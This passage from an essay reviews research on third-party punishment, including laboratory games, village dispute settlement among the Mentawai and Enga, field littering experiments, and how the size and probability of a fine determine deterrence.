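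The signal fails if punishing costs trustworthy and untrustworthy people too similar an amount. If it cost an untrustworthy person only 4 points, he would punish too, and observers would learn nothing. In Jordan's experiments, other players entrusted more money to people who had punished a selfish stranger, and the punishers did return more. But when bystanders could also show their character by helping someone, punishing became a weaker signal and people punished less.

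People may also dislike punishers, because punishment does harm and observers can attribute it to spite or a wish to get ahead as easily as to fairness. A 2022 experiment by Tommaso Batistoni, Pat Barclay and Nichola Raihani gave only partial support to the signalling theory. People spent more on punishing when others could see it, but competing to be chosen as a partner had no clear further effect, and observers preferred generous helpers more strongly than they preferred generous punishers.

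In a 2004 model by Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary, costly punishment spreads because people who see it are less likely to attack the punisher later. A punisher could therefore benefit from being feared even if nobody likes her, as long as others don't band together against her or avoid her altogether.

### Revenge, deterrence and equality

If a cheat never finds out that he was punished, people who want to deter cheats should see little point in the punishment, but those who want retribution may be satisfied that he suffered. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* used this difference to separate the two motives among 111 men in Zurich.

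Two players each entrusted 5 francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee decided whether to return 0, 25 or 50% to one player, while a computer decided what the other would get. In the third-party condition, the player whose return came from the computer could punish the trustee for cheating the other player. He had another 5 francs, and each 0.10 he spent took 0.20 from the trustee. The trustee received a letter about the fine if the punishment was open, but not if it was hidden. With hidden punishment, he could not work out from his final payment that someone had fined him, because he knew neither the multiplier nor the computer's choice.

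Even when punishment was hidden, third parties punished trustees who had returned nothing more often than they punished fairer trustees. They also seemed to spend more on punishing them, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hidden punishment of the worst returns was weaker when a computer had made the trustee's decision. Envy or a dislike of unequal payoffs would apply equally whoever made the decision, so neither can fully explain the results.

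Open punishment was more common and more severe, so being able to send a message also mattered. Victims were more inclined than outsiders to punish even when the punishment was hidden, but the two groups did not differ measurably in how much they valued sending a message. This fits the earlier Zurich finding that victims punish more, and suggests that they do so mostly because they want to see the offender suffer. The motive for sending a message is harder to interpret, because a punisher might want the trustee to learn a lesson or simply to feel bad.

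After the games, participants rated deterrence at 3.06 out of 5 as a reason for their own decisions and retribution at 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly spent more on open than on hidden punishment, but retribution ratings did not predict how participants punished. People may not recognise retribution as a motive in themselves, or may not want to admit it.

Many people don't want to punish at all. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) reports a study in which 2,010 people from samples representative of Britain and the United States played six short online games. In each game, a player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. For each case, participants decided whether to pay to punish that player, usually spending 10 pence to remove 30. The games differed in who was richer after the theft, so each motive for punishing would produce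 a different pattern across the 12 decisions.

A victim who wants revenge can be expected to punish a thief even if the thief is still the poorer of the two, whereas someone who wants equal payoffs would punish only if the thief ended up richer. In the only third-party game, the thief ended with 90 pence, the victim with 50 pence and the participant with 1 pound. A participant who punished the thief could not have been acting out of envy, because she was richer than the thief.

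| Pattern across all six games | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Never punished | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Punished only to avoid having less than the thief | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Punished only to make everyone's payoffs more equal | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Punished every deliberate theft, to enforce a norm | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Punished only thefts from themselves, to deter the thief | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fitted no predicted pattern exactly | 42.2% | 39.0% |

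When Claessens and colleagues allowed for occasional mistakes, never punishing remained the most likely strategy, followed by egalitarian punishment. This result is a problem for the view that punishers are mainly trying to improve behaviour. It also makes a fine harder for offenders to interpret, since the punisher may have had any of several motives.

The patterns are strict, however. A participant who was enforcing a norm would still look like an egalitarian if she thought theft acceptable unless it left the thief richer than the victim. Another common pattern was to punish only the theft in the third-party game. This could show special concern for strangers, but that theft left thief and victim 40 pence apart, the widest gap in the study. About 38% of participants also doubted that their decisions affected anyone else's money.

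Among those who never punished, 72% said they would have punished if it had been free. People with more generous attitudes towards others were more likely to be in this group, so refusing to punish is not necessarily a sign of selfishness.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

If second-order free riders also risk a fine, they could lose money by not punishing. In the opening table, when there is one free rider, a punisher earns 0.3 less than a cooperator who never punishes. A fine of more than 0.3 on the non-punisher would leave the punisher better off of the two. But someone has to impose this fine too, and a selfish person would rather leave it to others. Adding another level of punishment creates the same problem there, unless people at some level are willing to punish without a return.

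Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, tested whether people are willing to do this. They put 254 students in Newcastle, England, and 262 in Sonipat, India, into groups with two players and either one or three third parties. Each player had 40 points and could send 16 of them, which were then tripled. Each third party had 60 points and could assign up to ten deduction points to each player, at the usual rate of one point spent for three deducted. In some of the groups with three third parties, the third parties could also fine one another at the same rate after seeing whom each had punished. Everyone played once and anonymously.

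The table shows what a player would earn, after average fines, by cooperating or defecting when the other player cooperates. Without fines, the player would earn 72 by cooperating and 88 by defecting.

| Place | Third parties | Groups | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | One | 23 | 70.4 | 76.3 | 67.4% |
| UK | Three | 18 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 80.6% |
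| UK | Three, able to fine one another | 19 | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.2% |
| India | One | 19 | 72.0 | 84.2 | 47.4% |
| India | Three | 21 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 54.8% |
| India | Three, able to fine one another | 20 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 57.5% |

In Newcastle, a lone third party assigned an average of about 3.9 deduction points to a defector whose partner had cooperated. With three third parties, the average fell to about 2.4 each, as we would expect if people leave punishment to others, but the defector's total fine still nearly doubled, from about 12 points to 22. When third parties could fine one another, each assigned the defector about 3.3 points, and defecting on a cooperator became clearly unprofitable. Players still earned less by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too, so a player did best by doing whatever she expected her partner to do.

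Third parties in Newcastle fined colleagues both for punishing too little and for punishing too much. They fined a colleague in 55% of cases when he had punished such a defector less than they had, and in 48% of cases when he had punished one of two mutual cooperators more than they had. The second figure is stronger evidence of a norm, because dislike of inequality could explain the first. A colleague who fails to punish keeps more money, so fining him narrows the gap. But a colleague who pays to punish a cooperator is already poorer than the people who then fine him.

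In Sonipat, a lone third party punished such a defector in only 37% of cases, compared with 83% in Newcastle. Individual third parties there did not punish less when others were present. They often fined other third parties who were too lenient on a defector, but they were not reliably more likely to fine those who punished cooperators. With three third parties, defecting on a cooperator paid almost the same as cooperating, but it became more profitable again when the third parties could fine one another.

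Kamei and colleagues explain the British results with a model in which people want to punish about as much as others do. A third party who spends *p* on punishment when the average is *m* has satisfaction

−*p* − *φ*(*p* − *m*)²,

where *φ* measures how much she dislikes standing out. Her best choice is *m* − 1/(2*φ*). If others spend 4 points and *φ* is 0.5, she spends 3. The researchers take the average as given, but if everyone followed this rule, each person would spend a little less than the average and punishment would gradually disappear. Fines for leniency could stop that decline. The model fits the Newcastle results reasonably well. In India it is only compatible with them, since weak punishment could reflect a weak norm or have some other cause.

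The change in incentives did not measurably change cooperation in either country. Players decided only once, so they had no chance to learn from being fined. With about 20 groups in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Fines also reduced the earnings of people who behaved well. In Newcastle, when third parties could fine one another, a mutual cooperator lost to fines nearly 8 of the 72 points they would otherwise have earned.

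*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) uses an evolutionary model to suggest what could stop second-order free riders, who help others but never punish, from spreading. In the model, people help those with a good reputation, punish those with a bad one, and pass on help they have just received. Someone who helps everyone and never punishes also helps defectors, which gives him a bad reputation and exposes him to fines. If there were no defectors to punish, nobody could tell him apart from a punisher, and free riders like him could spread unnoticed. A small population of defectors therefore protects punishers by exposing the cooperators who would otherwise replace them.

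If punishers lose little enough relative to the harm they inflict, and helping is valuable enough, the population ends up better off than without punishment. But punishers have to be fairly common at the start, or defectors take over completely. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's reputation and never makes a mistake. This is more plausible in a small camp than in a city, although the small societies described earlier generally punished less.

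## Whether bystanders punish outside the standard game

About 60% of bystanders in the Zurich experiment punished a dictator who gave nothing, so he could expect to lose most of what he had gained by not sharing equally. If only 5% had punished him, just as severely, his expected loss would have been about 3.5 points, and he could have ignored them. Whether bystanders can restrain selfishness therefore depends heavily on how many of them act when no experimenter has arranged the situation, and most evidence from outside the standard game suggests that few do.

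### When punishing is the only thing to do

A third party whose only task is to assign deduction points can easily tell what the experiment is about. Psychologists call such hints about the expected behaviour experimental demand. The strategy method adds another hint, since a list of possible gifts with a blank beside each suggests that the answers should differ. The offender also can't retaliate, so punishing him costs her only money she has just received in the experiment.

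Changing the options in a game can change behaviour a good deal. The economist John List reported in 2007 that far fewer dictators gave anything away once they could also take money from the recipient. Dictators in the usual game may therefore give partly because giving is the only thing they can do, and the same could be true of bystanders who punish.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, tested this with a game designed to remove such hints. Victims of unfair treatment still punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the unfair player's gains than moral anger at him. A second experiment suggested that people misjudge how they would feel about unfairness when they only imagine it, which could inflate punishment under the strategy method. Such inflation is hard to reconcile with the finding by Jordan and colleagues that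 bystanders punish about as much with the strategy method as without it.

*The unresponsive avenger*, a 2018 paper by Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough, reports five experiments on insults. They used a method from aggression research that lets participants harm another person without the experiment appearing to be about justice. A stranger insulted some participants, while others saw a stranger insult either their friend or someone they didn't know. Those who were insulted became angry and punished the insulter, and friends of the victim did the same to a lesser degree. Participants who saw someone they didn't know being insulted were only modestly angry, and in four of the five experiments they did not punish the insulter. The researchers suspect that witnesses in the fifth punished to avoid the experimenter's disapproval.

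Victims punished under the same procedure, so it could detect punishment. But an insult differs from cheating, and a witness may think the insulted person should decide how to respond. This objection applies less to the 2013 experiment, which concerned unfairness. The result for friends matters outside the laboratory, where many people who see an offence know the victim.

### Choosing not to look

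In the standard game, the third party also has no choice about seeing the offence. In *Avoidance of altruistic punishment*, Mitsuishi and Kawamura (2024) gave participants that choice. In each of 30 rounds, they could avoid a deck that exposed them to unequal divisions of money. The study consisted of three online experiments with 810 participants in total, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's summary.

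People avoided that deck even when they had no power to punish, so they seem to dislike simply watching selfishness. They avoided it more when they could punish the selfish person directly, which suggests they also wanted to avoid deciding whether to punish. Those who had avoided the deck but saw an unfair division anyway still punished it. All three experiments produced these results. People were less inclined to look away when they could punish indirectly, according to Osaka Metropolitan University.

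This suggests that demand effects are only part of the explanation. Some people will punish if they have to decide, but would rather avoid the decision. If 60% of people would punish an offence committed in front of them, but half of those avoid seeing it, the offender faces a 30% chance of punishment from each potential witness. Looking away is usually easier in a street or an office than it was in this experiment.

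### What third parties do in village disputes

Anthropologists can count third parties' responses to real offences. Singh and Garfield (2022) collected 444 cases among the Mentawai, who grow sago, raise pigs and hunt on the Indonesian island of Siberut. Manvir Singh lived in one community for more than seven months in 2017 and interviewed 95 people in that community and neighbouring ones. The usual response to theft, adultery or suspected sorcery is a payment called *tulou*, which the offender's side makes to the victim's side. By a common rule of thumb, a man who steals a pig owes two, one as a replacement and one as a penalty.

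In the 302 cases with reliable details, Singh and Garfield found no third party who demanded a payment on the victim's behalf, seized an offender's property or attacked him. The demand always came from the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives. Four offenders refused to pay, and each time the victim or immediate family seized their goods. Singh and Garfield don't count the victim's close relatives as third parties, which is reasonable because they usually receive part of the payment.

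If the 302 cases were a random sample, finding no third-party punishment among them would mean that third parties probably punish fewer than 1% of offences. But participants were asked to start with payments they had made or demanded themselves. The researchers also set aside cases that ended in other ways, such as a counterattack, some of which might have involved outsiders. One participant described a coordinated execution elsewhere in the south of the island. The true rate may therefore be above zero, but it seems unlikely to be close to the rates in the games.

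About half of the disputes involved a mediator, and roughly three-quarters of the unofficial mediators belonged to neither side's clan. Most were elders or shamans. In one case, a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, and the owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and much else. About thirty people attended the hearing, many from uninvolved clans. The two local officials who mediated suggested dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows from the demand, and the owner's family agreed. The mediators reduced the offender's losses, whereas a third party in the dictator game can only add to them.

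Singh and Garfield argue that *tulou* serves mainly to repair relations between the two sides. Offenders were less likely to pay when the victim belonged to their own clan, where relations are more secure, and 17% of offences led to no payment. But they acknowledge that people may simply be more lenient with relatives.

*The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) found a similar emphasis among the Enga, highland farmers in Papua New Guinea. Wiessner followed 333 cases in village courts, where local magistrates hear both sides in the open before a crowd of 30 to more than 200. The magistrates can impose fines and jail sentences, but they usually ordered compensation and never recommended jail or called the police. Forty-six percent of the cases began with some form of violent retaliation.

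The crowd is the closest equivalent to the bystanders in a game, although it also includes relatives and others with a stake. Wiessner recorded its behaviour in 311 of the cases:

| Dispute | Cases | Crowd ridiculed or swore at a party | Crowd members gave money towards the settlement at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 132 | 25 | 6 |
| Property | 86 | 6 | 7 |
| Assault | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| Land | 58 | 3 | 1 |
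| All | 311 | 35 | 17 |

The crowd turned on someone in 11% of cases, mostly over adultery or extreme domestic violence. In the other disputes, it was as likely to help pay the compensation as to mock anyone. In one hearing, the wife of a heavy drinker wanted a divorce because he neglected his family. A leader in the crowd, who like the husband had lost his father young, paid 160 kina to compensate her and give the husband another chance.

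Such help can also carry a threat, because people can refuse to give it. Wiessner followed up 42 settlements and found that distant relatives and people unrelated to the offender made up 39% of the main contributors. In three cases nobody helped, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender. Withholding money costs a neighbour nothing, but it leaves the offender with the whole bill. The Enga thus have a sanction that grows heavier with each offence, although it would not count as punishment for researchers who require the punisher to give something up.

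Third parties also make sanctions possible by giving evidence. Witnesses came forward in 24% of the cases. Wiessner thinks they were willing to do so partly because an offender who expects to pay compensation and be forgiven has less reason to take revenge on a witness. In the standard game, the experimenter tells the third party exactly what happened, so no witnesses are needed.

### Private wrongs and shared dangers

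Most of the Mentawai offences were private wrongs such as theft and adultery. Singh and Garfield suggest this is why their results differ from those for the Turkana, who punish men for cowardice on raids. A coward endangers everyone fighting beside him, while a pig thief harms one family. Wiessner gives a similar example from North America, where groups such as the Comanche whipped unruly young men and killed their horses when an undertaking like a buffalo hunt required discipline. If the young men showed remorse, their punishers gave them new horses and weapons.

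Someone whose safety depends on a raid or whose food depends on a hunt is also a victim of the offence, so these cases are more like peer punishment than like a bystander fining a stingy player in a dictator game.

Third parties sometimes punish private wrongs. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh examined reports of 97 offences among the Kiowa, mounted hunters of North America, and found third-party punishment in 6.6% of them. In all three societies they studied, which also included the Mentawai and the Nuer of South Sudan, third parties tried to settle the conflict more often than they punished.

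For *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), Garfield, Ringen and colleagues searched ethnographic texts on 131 mostly non-industrial societies for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and violations of religious or food norms. They found at least one type of punishment in 66% of the societies. Physical punishment appeared in 38%, fines and other material penalties in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%.

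These figures count the societies with a form of punishment on record. They don't measure how often offences led to it. Garfield and colleagues also did not separate punishment by third parties from punishment by victims, or formal penalties from personal ones. Among the Tikopia of the Solomon Islands, for example, people thought it right for a wronged spouse to act against adultery, perhaps with help from relatives, but not for the wider community to act. Longer texts mentioned more punishments, and only one text explicitly said that a punishment did not apply, so ethnographers seem to record punishments much more readily than their absence.

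The study of ethnographic records by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concluded that punishment by third parties is common across societies. This is compatible with the low rates in the Mentawai and Kiowa cases, because third parties could punish in most societies but punish only a few of the offences in each.

### Strangers in railway stations

Villagers have long histories with one another, and in the cross-cultural games, people in small communities punished the least. Third-party punishment may therefore matter more among strangers in cities. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, tested this in the main subway station in Athens, where a passenger who rebukes an offender is unlikely to meet him again. People working for the researchers littered or blocked the walking side of the escalator.

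Some passengers rebuked the people who broke the norms, so costly punishment of strangers exists outside the laboratory. Men intervened more often than women. Passengers were much less likely to react to littering than to someone blocking an escalator, although the norm against littering was better known. Blocking an escalator also delays the person behind, who is then a victim and not an uninvolved bystander, so the littering results are a better guide to how bystanders behave.

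Other researchers repeated the littering test in Bern, Zurich and New York. They found some enforcement in all three cities, more in Switzerland than in New York, but much less than in the usual laboratory games. People also preferred subtler sanctions to open confrontation. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that people intervened even less often where the ground was already littered. Enforcement may therefore be weakest where people have already begun to ignore a norm.

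Bettina Rockenbach, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis then varied the size of the offence at German train stations. According to the German science news service idw, the offender dropped either just a coffee cup or a cup and a bag of rubbish. Travellers did not punish the larger offence more, either by confronting the offender or by refusing to help him afterwards, but they worried more that he would retaliate. Bystanders in Zurich, who did not have to face the dictators they punished, did punish larger offences more.

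An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, published in 2014, found that people confronted offenders less when they could withhold help instead. Refusing to help a stranger pick up his things is safer than telling him off for littering, but he may not realize that the refusal is a response to the litter.

### Guala's critique and the replies

In *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala distinguished a narrow reading of punishment experiments, in which they measure a psychological disposition under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, in which they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real life. He accepted the narrow reading but argued that the wide one needs evidence from the field, and that anthropologists had found no small egalitarian society in which individuals enforce cooperation by punishing others at a loss to themselves.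 Economic historians had found that communities usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and keep its burden low.

The economists Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied that coordinated punishment also depends on individuals being willing to take part. They argued that punishment that leaves the punisher worse off is rare because so many people are willing to punish. If everyone expects cheats to be punished, few people cheat, and there is little punishment to observe.

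A threat of punishment may work even if it is rarely used, but that would explain a small number of punishments better than a low rate of punishment per offence. If the threat were keeping people honest, we would expect offences to be rare and most of them to be punished. Third parties punished none of the 302 Mentawai offences and about one in fifteen of the Kiowa offences. These recorded offences could be a misleading sample, since people may offend mainly when they expect to get away with it. The station experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided when and where to break the norm.

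Matthew Feinberg, Joey Cheng and Robb Willer replied differently to Guala, arguing that gossip is a widespread form of punishment that requires little sacrifice. This seems to me the most promising defence of the idea that bystanders enforce norms, although accepting it means giving up the claim that they sacrifice much to do so. It is also supported by a 2020 study of daily life by Catherine Molho and colleagues, in which 257 people reported 1,507 norm violations as they came across them and said how they had responded. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim or had more power. They were more likely to gossip if the offence was severe, or if they had less power or cared less about the offender.

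Gossip has its own weaknesses as a deterrent. In her earlier work among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, Wiessner found that gossip changed behaviour only to a limited extent and that competition or jealousy motivated about 30% of it. An offender may also never hear what others say about him. If he loses friends or business as a result of gossip, he can't always tell which offence was responsible.

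### What an offender could expect

The most direct estimate comes from people's memories of real conflicts. In 2020, Pedersen, McAuliffe and colleagues published accounts from 1,294 people in the United States and Japan. Witnesses who did not care about the victim's welfare punished the offender in only 1% to 2% of cases. Witnesses intervened more often for people they valued. Memories are unreliable, but people who want to look good would be more likely to overstate how often they intervened than to understate it.

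A crowd could still make punishment fairly likely even if each person in it rarely acts. If each witness has a 2% chance of punishing and decides independently, the chance that at least one will punish is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of witnesses. That gives 18% for ten witnesses and 45% for thirty. The real figures are probably lower because witnesses don't decide independently. Each can leave the punishing to someone else, as third parties in Newcastle partly did when there were three of them.

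I think there is a few per cent chance that a bystander will accept a loss to punish a minor offence against a stranger when there are one or two witnesses. Disapproving looks and gossip are more likely. Punishment is more likely if the witnesses are the victim's friends or if the offence endangers something they all depend on. Offenders still have more to fear from victims and their families, as pig thieves do among the Mentawai.

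## How the size and probability of a fine determine deterrence

Under the Mentawai rule of thumb, a man who steals a pig owes two. If he always had to pay, each theft would leave him one pig worse off. If he had to pay only two times in five, each theft would gain him one pig and lose him 0.8 of a pig on average, so stealing would be profitable. He breaks even when the chance of having to pay is 50%.

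Economists call a person risk-neutral if he cares only about his average earnings and not about how much they vary. A fine deters a risk-neutral offender when

*p* × *f* > *g*,

where *g* is what he gains from the offence, *f* is the size of the fine and *p* is the probability that someone imposes it. The ratio *f*/*g* is the intensity of the fine, and the break-even probability is 1 divided by the intensity. A fine of ten times the gain deters if offenders face it more than 10% of the time. If a lone witness punishes only 2% of the time, as people's memories of real conflicts suggest, the fine has to be more than 50 times the gain.

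A third party in the Zurich dictator game could not have imposed such a fine, because by spending all 50 of her points she could take only 150 from the dictator. That is three times what he gained by giving nothing instead of half. Even if she spent all 50 points each time she punished, she would have had to punish more than a third of the time to deter him.

Bystanders sometimes fine people who have done nothing wrong, which weakens deterrence. If everyone loses 20 points whatever they do, nobody has a reason to behave better. Only the difference deters, so the full condition is

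expected fine for breaking the rule − expected fine for keeping it > *g*.

When several bystanders can punish an offender, their expected fines add up. If each of *n* bystanders fines the offender *f* with probability *p*, the offender loses *npf* on average, whether or not the bystanders decide independently.

An offender also has to decide before he knows whether anyone will punish him, so he responds to the fine he expects, not the one he would actually get. He may break the rule and regret it if he underestimates the fine, while a weak threat may be enough to deter him if he overestimates it. Finally, breaking a rule is a gamble. A risk-averse person will give up some average earnings to avoid it, so a smaller expected fine may deter him, while someone who enjoys gambling needs a larger one.

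### Break-even points in the Zurich games

About 60% of third parties punished a dictator who gave nothing, and those who did took about 70 points, so he lost 42 points on average. He had kept 50 points more than a dictator who gave half, so he still came out 8 points ahead. To make giving nothing unprofitable, either 71% of third parties would have had to impose fines of that size, or the 60% who punished would have had to take 83 points on average.

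Third parties fined dictators roughly in proportion to how far their transfers fell short of an equal split, so we can also calculate whether keeping each extra point was profitable. Each deduction point took 3 points from the dictator, so keeping an extra point was unprofitable only if it increased his fine by more than a third of a deduction point.

| Source of the fine | Deduction points for each extra point kept | Dictator's loss for each extra point kept |
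|---|---|---|
| Outsiders from another pair | 0.207 | 0.62 |
| Third parties in the three-player game | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Recipients' guesses about those third parties | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Victims | 0.454 | 1.36 |

Only victims imposed fines larger than the dictator's gain from keeping more. A dictator who gave nothing to a recipient with the power to punish gained 50 points and lost about 68. The fines that recipients guessed would almost exactly cancel the gain. If dictators expected the same fines, they would have thought that the amount they gave would hardly affect their earnings, but Fehr and Fischbacher did not ask them what they expected.

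In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gained 10 points by defecting. The next table compares the share of people who punished with the share needed to cancel that gain, leaving aside fines on cooperators for now.

| Offence and possible punisher | Average fine from those who punished | Break-even probability | Share who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting on a cooperator, one third party | 21.9 | 46% | 45.8% |
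| Defecting on a defector, one third party | 8.4 | None | 20.8% |
| Defecting on a cooperator, outsider from another pair | 15.8 | 63% | 58.7% |
| Defecting, victim or fellow defector | 37.8 | 26% | 66.7% |

In the top row, the expected fine for defecting nearly equals the gain. A player who defected on a cooperator expected to lose 10.06 points, slightly more than he gained. But third parties also took an average of 0.25 points from players who cooperated with a cooperator. Defecting therefore raised the expected fine by only 9.81 points, which made it profitable by a fifth of a point. There were only 24 third parties, so one more punisher would have reversed the result.

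When both players defected, each could expect to lose 1.75 points to punishment. Third parties who punished deducted less than the 10 points a defector gained, so fines of this size could not have deterred defection even if every third party had imposed them. A player does not know what his partner will do, but with a single third party he earns more by defecting in either case.

Partners fined one another much more effectively than outsiders did. Partners took an average of 25.2 points from a defector and 2.0 from a cooperator, so defecting left a player about 13 points worse off overall. Outsiders from another pair took 9.3 points from someone who defected on a cooperator and 1.8 from a cooperator, which left the defector 2.5 points ahead.

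Darcet and Sornette, in *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, argue that people evolved a tendency to punish at about the level that best serves each individual when everyone expects everyone else to punish too. They apply this idea to the third-party game, among others. It might explain why the fines in the three-player games came so close to the break-even point. But that closeness may be a coincidence, because the experimenters chose the rate of three points for one, and the fines from outsiders and victims who punished at the same rate were well away from break-even, on opposite sides of it.

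### Several bystanders and too much punishment

Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that it takes more than one third party to enforce the norm, and thought that there would often be more than one in real life. If two third parties each fined players as the lone third party did in their experiment, a defector would be fined 19.6 points more than a cooperator if his partner cooperated, and 3.1 points more if his partner defected. A player who thought his partner was more than 42% likely to cooperate would then expect to earn more by cooperating too. It would take seven third parties to make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did.

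*Group size effect and over-punishment in the case of third party enforcement* (Kamei, 2020) tested whether people punish less when others can also punish. Two players faced much the same prisoner's dilemma as in Zurich, in groups with one, two, four or ten human third parties. Each third party decided how much to punish at every group size. They punished only slightly less as their number grew, so the total fine rose substantially. According to Kamei's 2018 working paper of the same title, four third parties were enough to make defecting unprofitable.

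With ten third parties, defectors lost far more than was needed to deter them, and some cooperators lost money too. If ten third parties each fined a defector as much as the lone one did in Zurich, he would lose about 100 points for an offence that gained him 10, and they would spend another 34 points between them. The offence itself reduced the two players' combined earnings by only 20 points, because the defector gained 10 and his partner lost 30.

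A fine that deters everyone costs nothing, however large it is, because nobody pays it. Excessive fines are wasteful because some people defect anyway and have to pay them. Fines on cooperators are a more persistent problem because people still pay them when everyone cooperates.

Kamei attributes the excessive fines to what third parties believed about one another. Third parties generally expected others to punish defectors severely, and those who expected more punishment from others also punished more. When third parties could vote on rules for punishing, they prevented some of the fines on cooperators and reduced the excessive fines on defectors. Kamei suggests that this is why the Turkana decide collectively how to punish a coward.

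Two related experiments by Kamei, also with human punishers, suggest that third parties need to act separately but be aware of one another. In *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma* (2017), defecting remained profitable when there was a single third party, as in Zurich, or when two had to agree on one fine. Two who decided independently could make it unprofitable. In *The Role of Visibility on Third Party Punishment Actions* (2018), a third party fined much more heavily when a third party in a different group could see the fines.

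### Experiments in which a rule imposes the fine

Human punishers decide how often and how severely to punish, so researchers cannot easily vary one without the other. Many experiments therefore have a computer fine low contributors in a public goods game, so that players face a known risk.

Xiao and Houser (2011), in *Punish in public*, used a fine that was deliberately too small. In their 2006 working paper, *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, groups of four students played 30 rounds with 10 experimental dollars each per round. Each dollar contributed paid 0.5 dollars to every group member. The computer had a 50% chance of checking each round, and when it did, it took up to 10% of the lowest contributor's earnings.

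Someone who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 25 dollars instead of 20, a gain of 5 dollars. The computer had a 50 percent chance of checking, and he lost 2.50 dollars if it did, so his expected fine was 1.25 dollars, a quarter of his gain. Even if the fine had been certain, it would have offset only half the gain.

When only the offender learned of the fine, people contributed less than in games without fines. By the last round, they contributed about a fifth of their money, compared with a third without fines. When the computer told the whole group about each fine, without naming the offender, contributions were higher than without fines in 26 of the 30 rounds. The fine was the same in both cases, so the condition for deterrence cannot explain the difference.

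Public fines may have worked because people who saw others being fined overestimated their own risk. To test this, Xiao and Houser ran another version in which the computer checked every round and told players so, but again told only the offender about a fine. Doubling the probability made almost no difference to contributions, which suggests that public fines did not work by making people overestimate their risk. The result also fits the deterrence condition, because a selfish player should ignore a fine of half his gain at any probability. But each version had only six groups, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

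Qin and Wang (2013), in *Using an exogenous mechanism to examine efficient probabilistic punishment*, varied both the size and probability of the fine, again with a rule that fined the lowest contributor. They kept the expected fine constant, just as a certain fine of 1 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a fine of 2 or a 10% chance of a fine of 10. A moderate fine with a 50% chance produced significantly more cooperation than either a severe fine with a 10% chance or a small, certain one, although risk-neutral players should respond to all three in the same way.

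Cooperation may therefore peak at a moderate probability. Because the comparison covers only three probabilities, the peak could be anywhere between 10% and 100%. It might also move if the expected fine were larger.

*Asymmetric Roles of Different Punishments under Centralized Sanctions* (2024) also used a computer as the punisher. 160 students at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in China played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and every group member received 0.4 for each token contributed. The computer fined anyone who contributed less than the group average. The fine was either one or three times the shortfall, and the computer imposed it either every round or at random.

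A below-average player who contributes one more token loses 0.6 tokens from the game itself, but he also raises the group average by 0.25, so his shortfall shrinks by 0.75. This reduces the small fine by 0.75 tokens and the large one by 2.25. Both reductions exceed the 0.6 tokens he loses, so either fine deters if it is certain. If the fines are random, the small one deters only if its probability is above 80%, while the large one needs only 27%.

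| Fine | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.45 | 25.07 |
| Small, random | 14.06 | 24.78 |
| Large, random | 15.09 | 24.30 |
| Small, every round | 16.13 | 23.46 |
| Large, every round | 18.15 | 25.60 |

Guaranteed fines raised contributions more than random fines of the same size. Larger fines clearly raised contributions further only when they were guaranteed, but they reduced outright free riding in both cases. None of the fines measurably changed average earnings relative to having no fines, because early fines offset much of what players gained from cooperating.

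The reported test statistics are too large to come from eight groups per condition, so the researchers seem to have counted each round as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The rule also doesn't fully explain the result, because a group could avoid all fines if everyone contributed nothing, since nobody would be below average. Players may have aimed above the average to be safe, and so raised it.

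### When the size of a human punisher's fine is uncertain

In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), the punishers were people in the same public-goods group as their targets, not bystanders. The 320 participants, recruited online, played 20 paid rounds in groups of four. In the control condition, each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In the other three conditions, it took a random amount averaging 3, with a range of 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6.

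Contributions fell when fines varied, even though risk-averse players should contribute more when free riding is riskier. In the control condition, 62% of players contributed at least 8 of their 10 units, compared with 31% when fines varied most. Average earnings per round fell from 10.1 to 5.6 units, below the 10 units each player would have earned if the group had contributed nothing and punished nobody.

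This does not rule out risk aversion, because the punishers changed their behaviour too. Average spending on punishment rose from 1.95 to 2.8 units, and spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 to 0.93. Generous contributors could therefore expect larger fines, which narrowed the difference in expected fines between contributing and free riding. When Salahshour and colleagues allowed for these changes in punishment, they no longer found a significant link between variable fines and contributions.

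Uncertainty can also make punishment less likely. In *Punishment and Cooperation in Stochastic Social Dilemmas*, Xiao and Kunreuther let people who had cooperated punish those who had not. Punishment worked less well when the outcomes of the game were partly random, and the data suggest that people were then less likely to punish a failure to cooperate.

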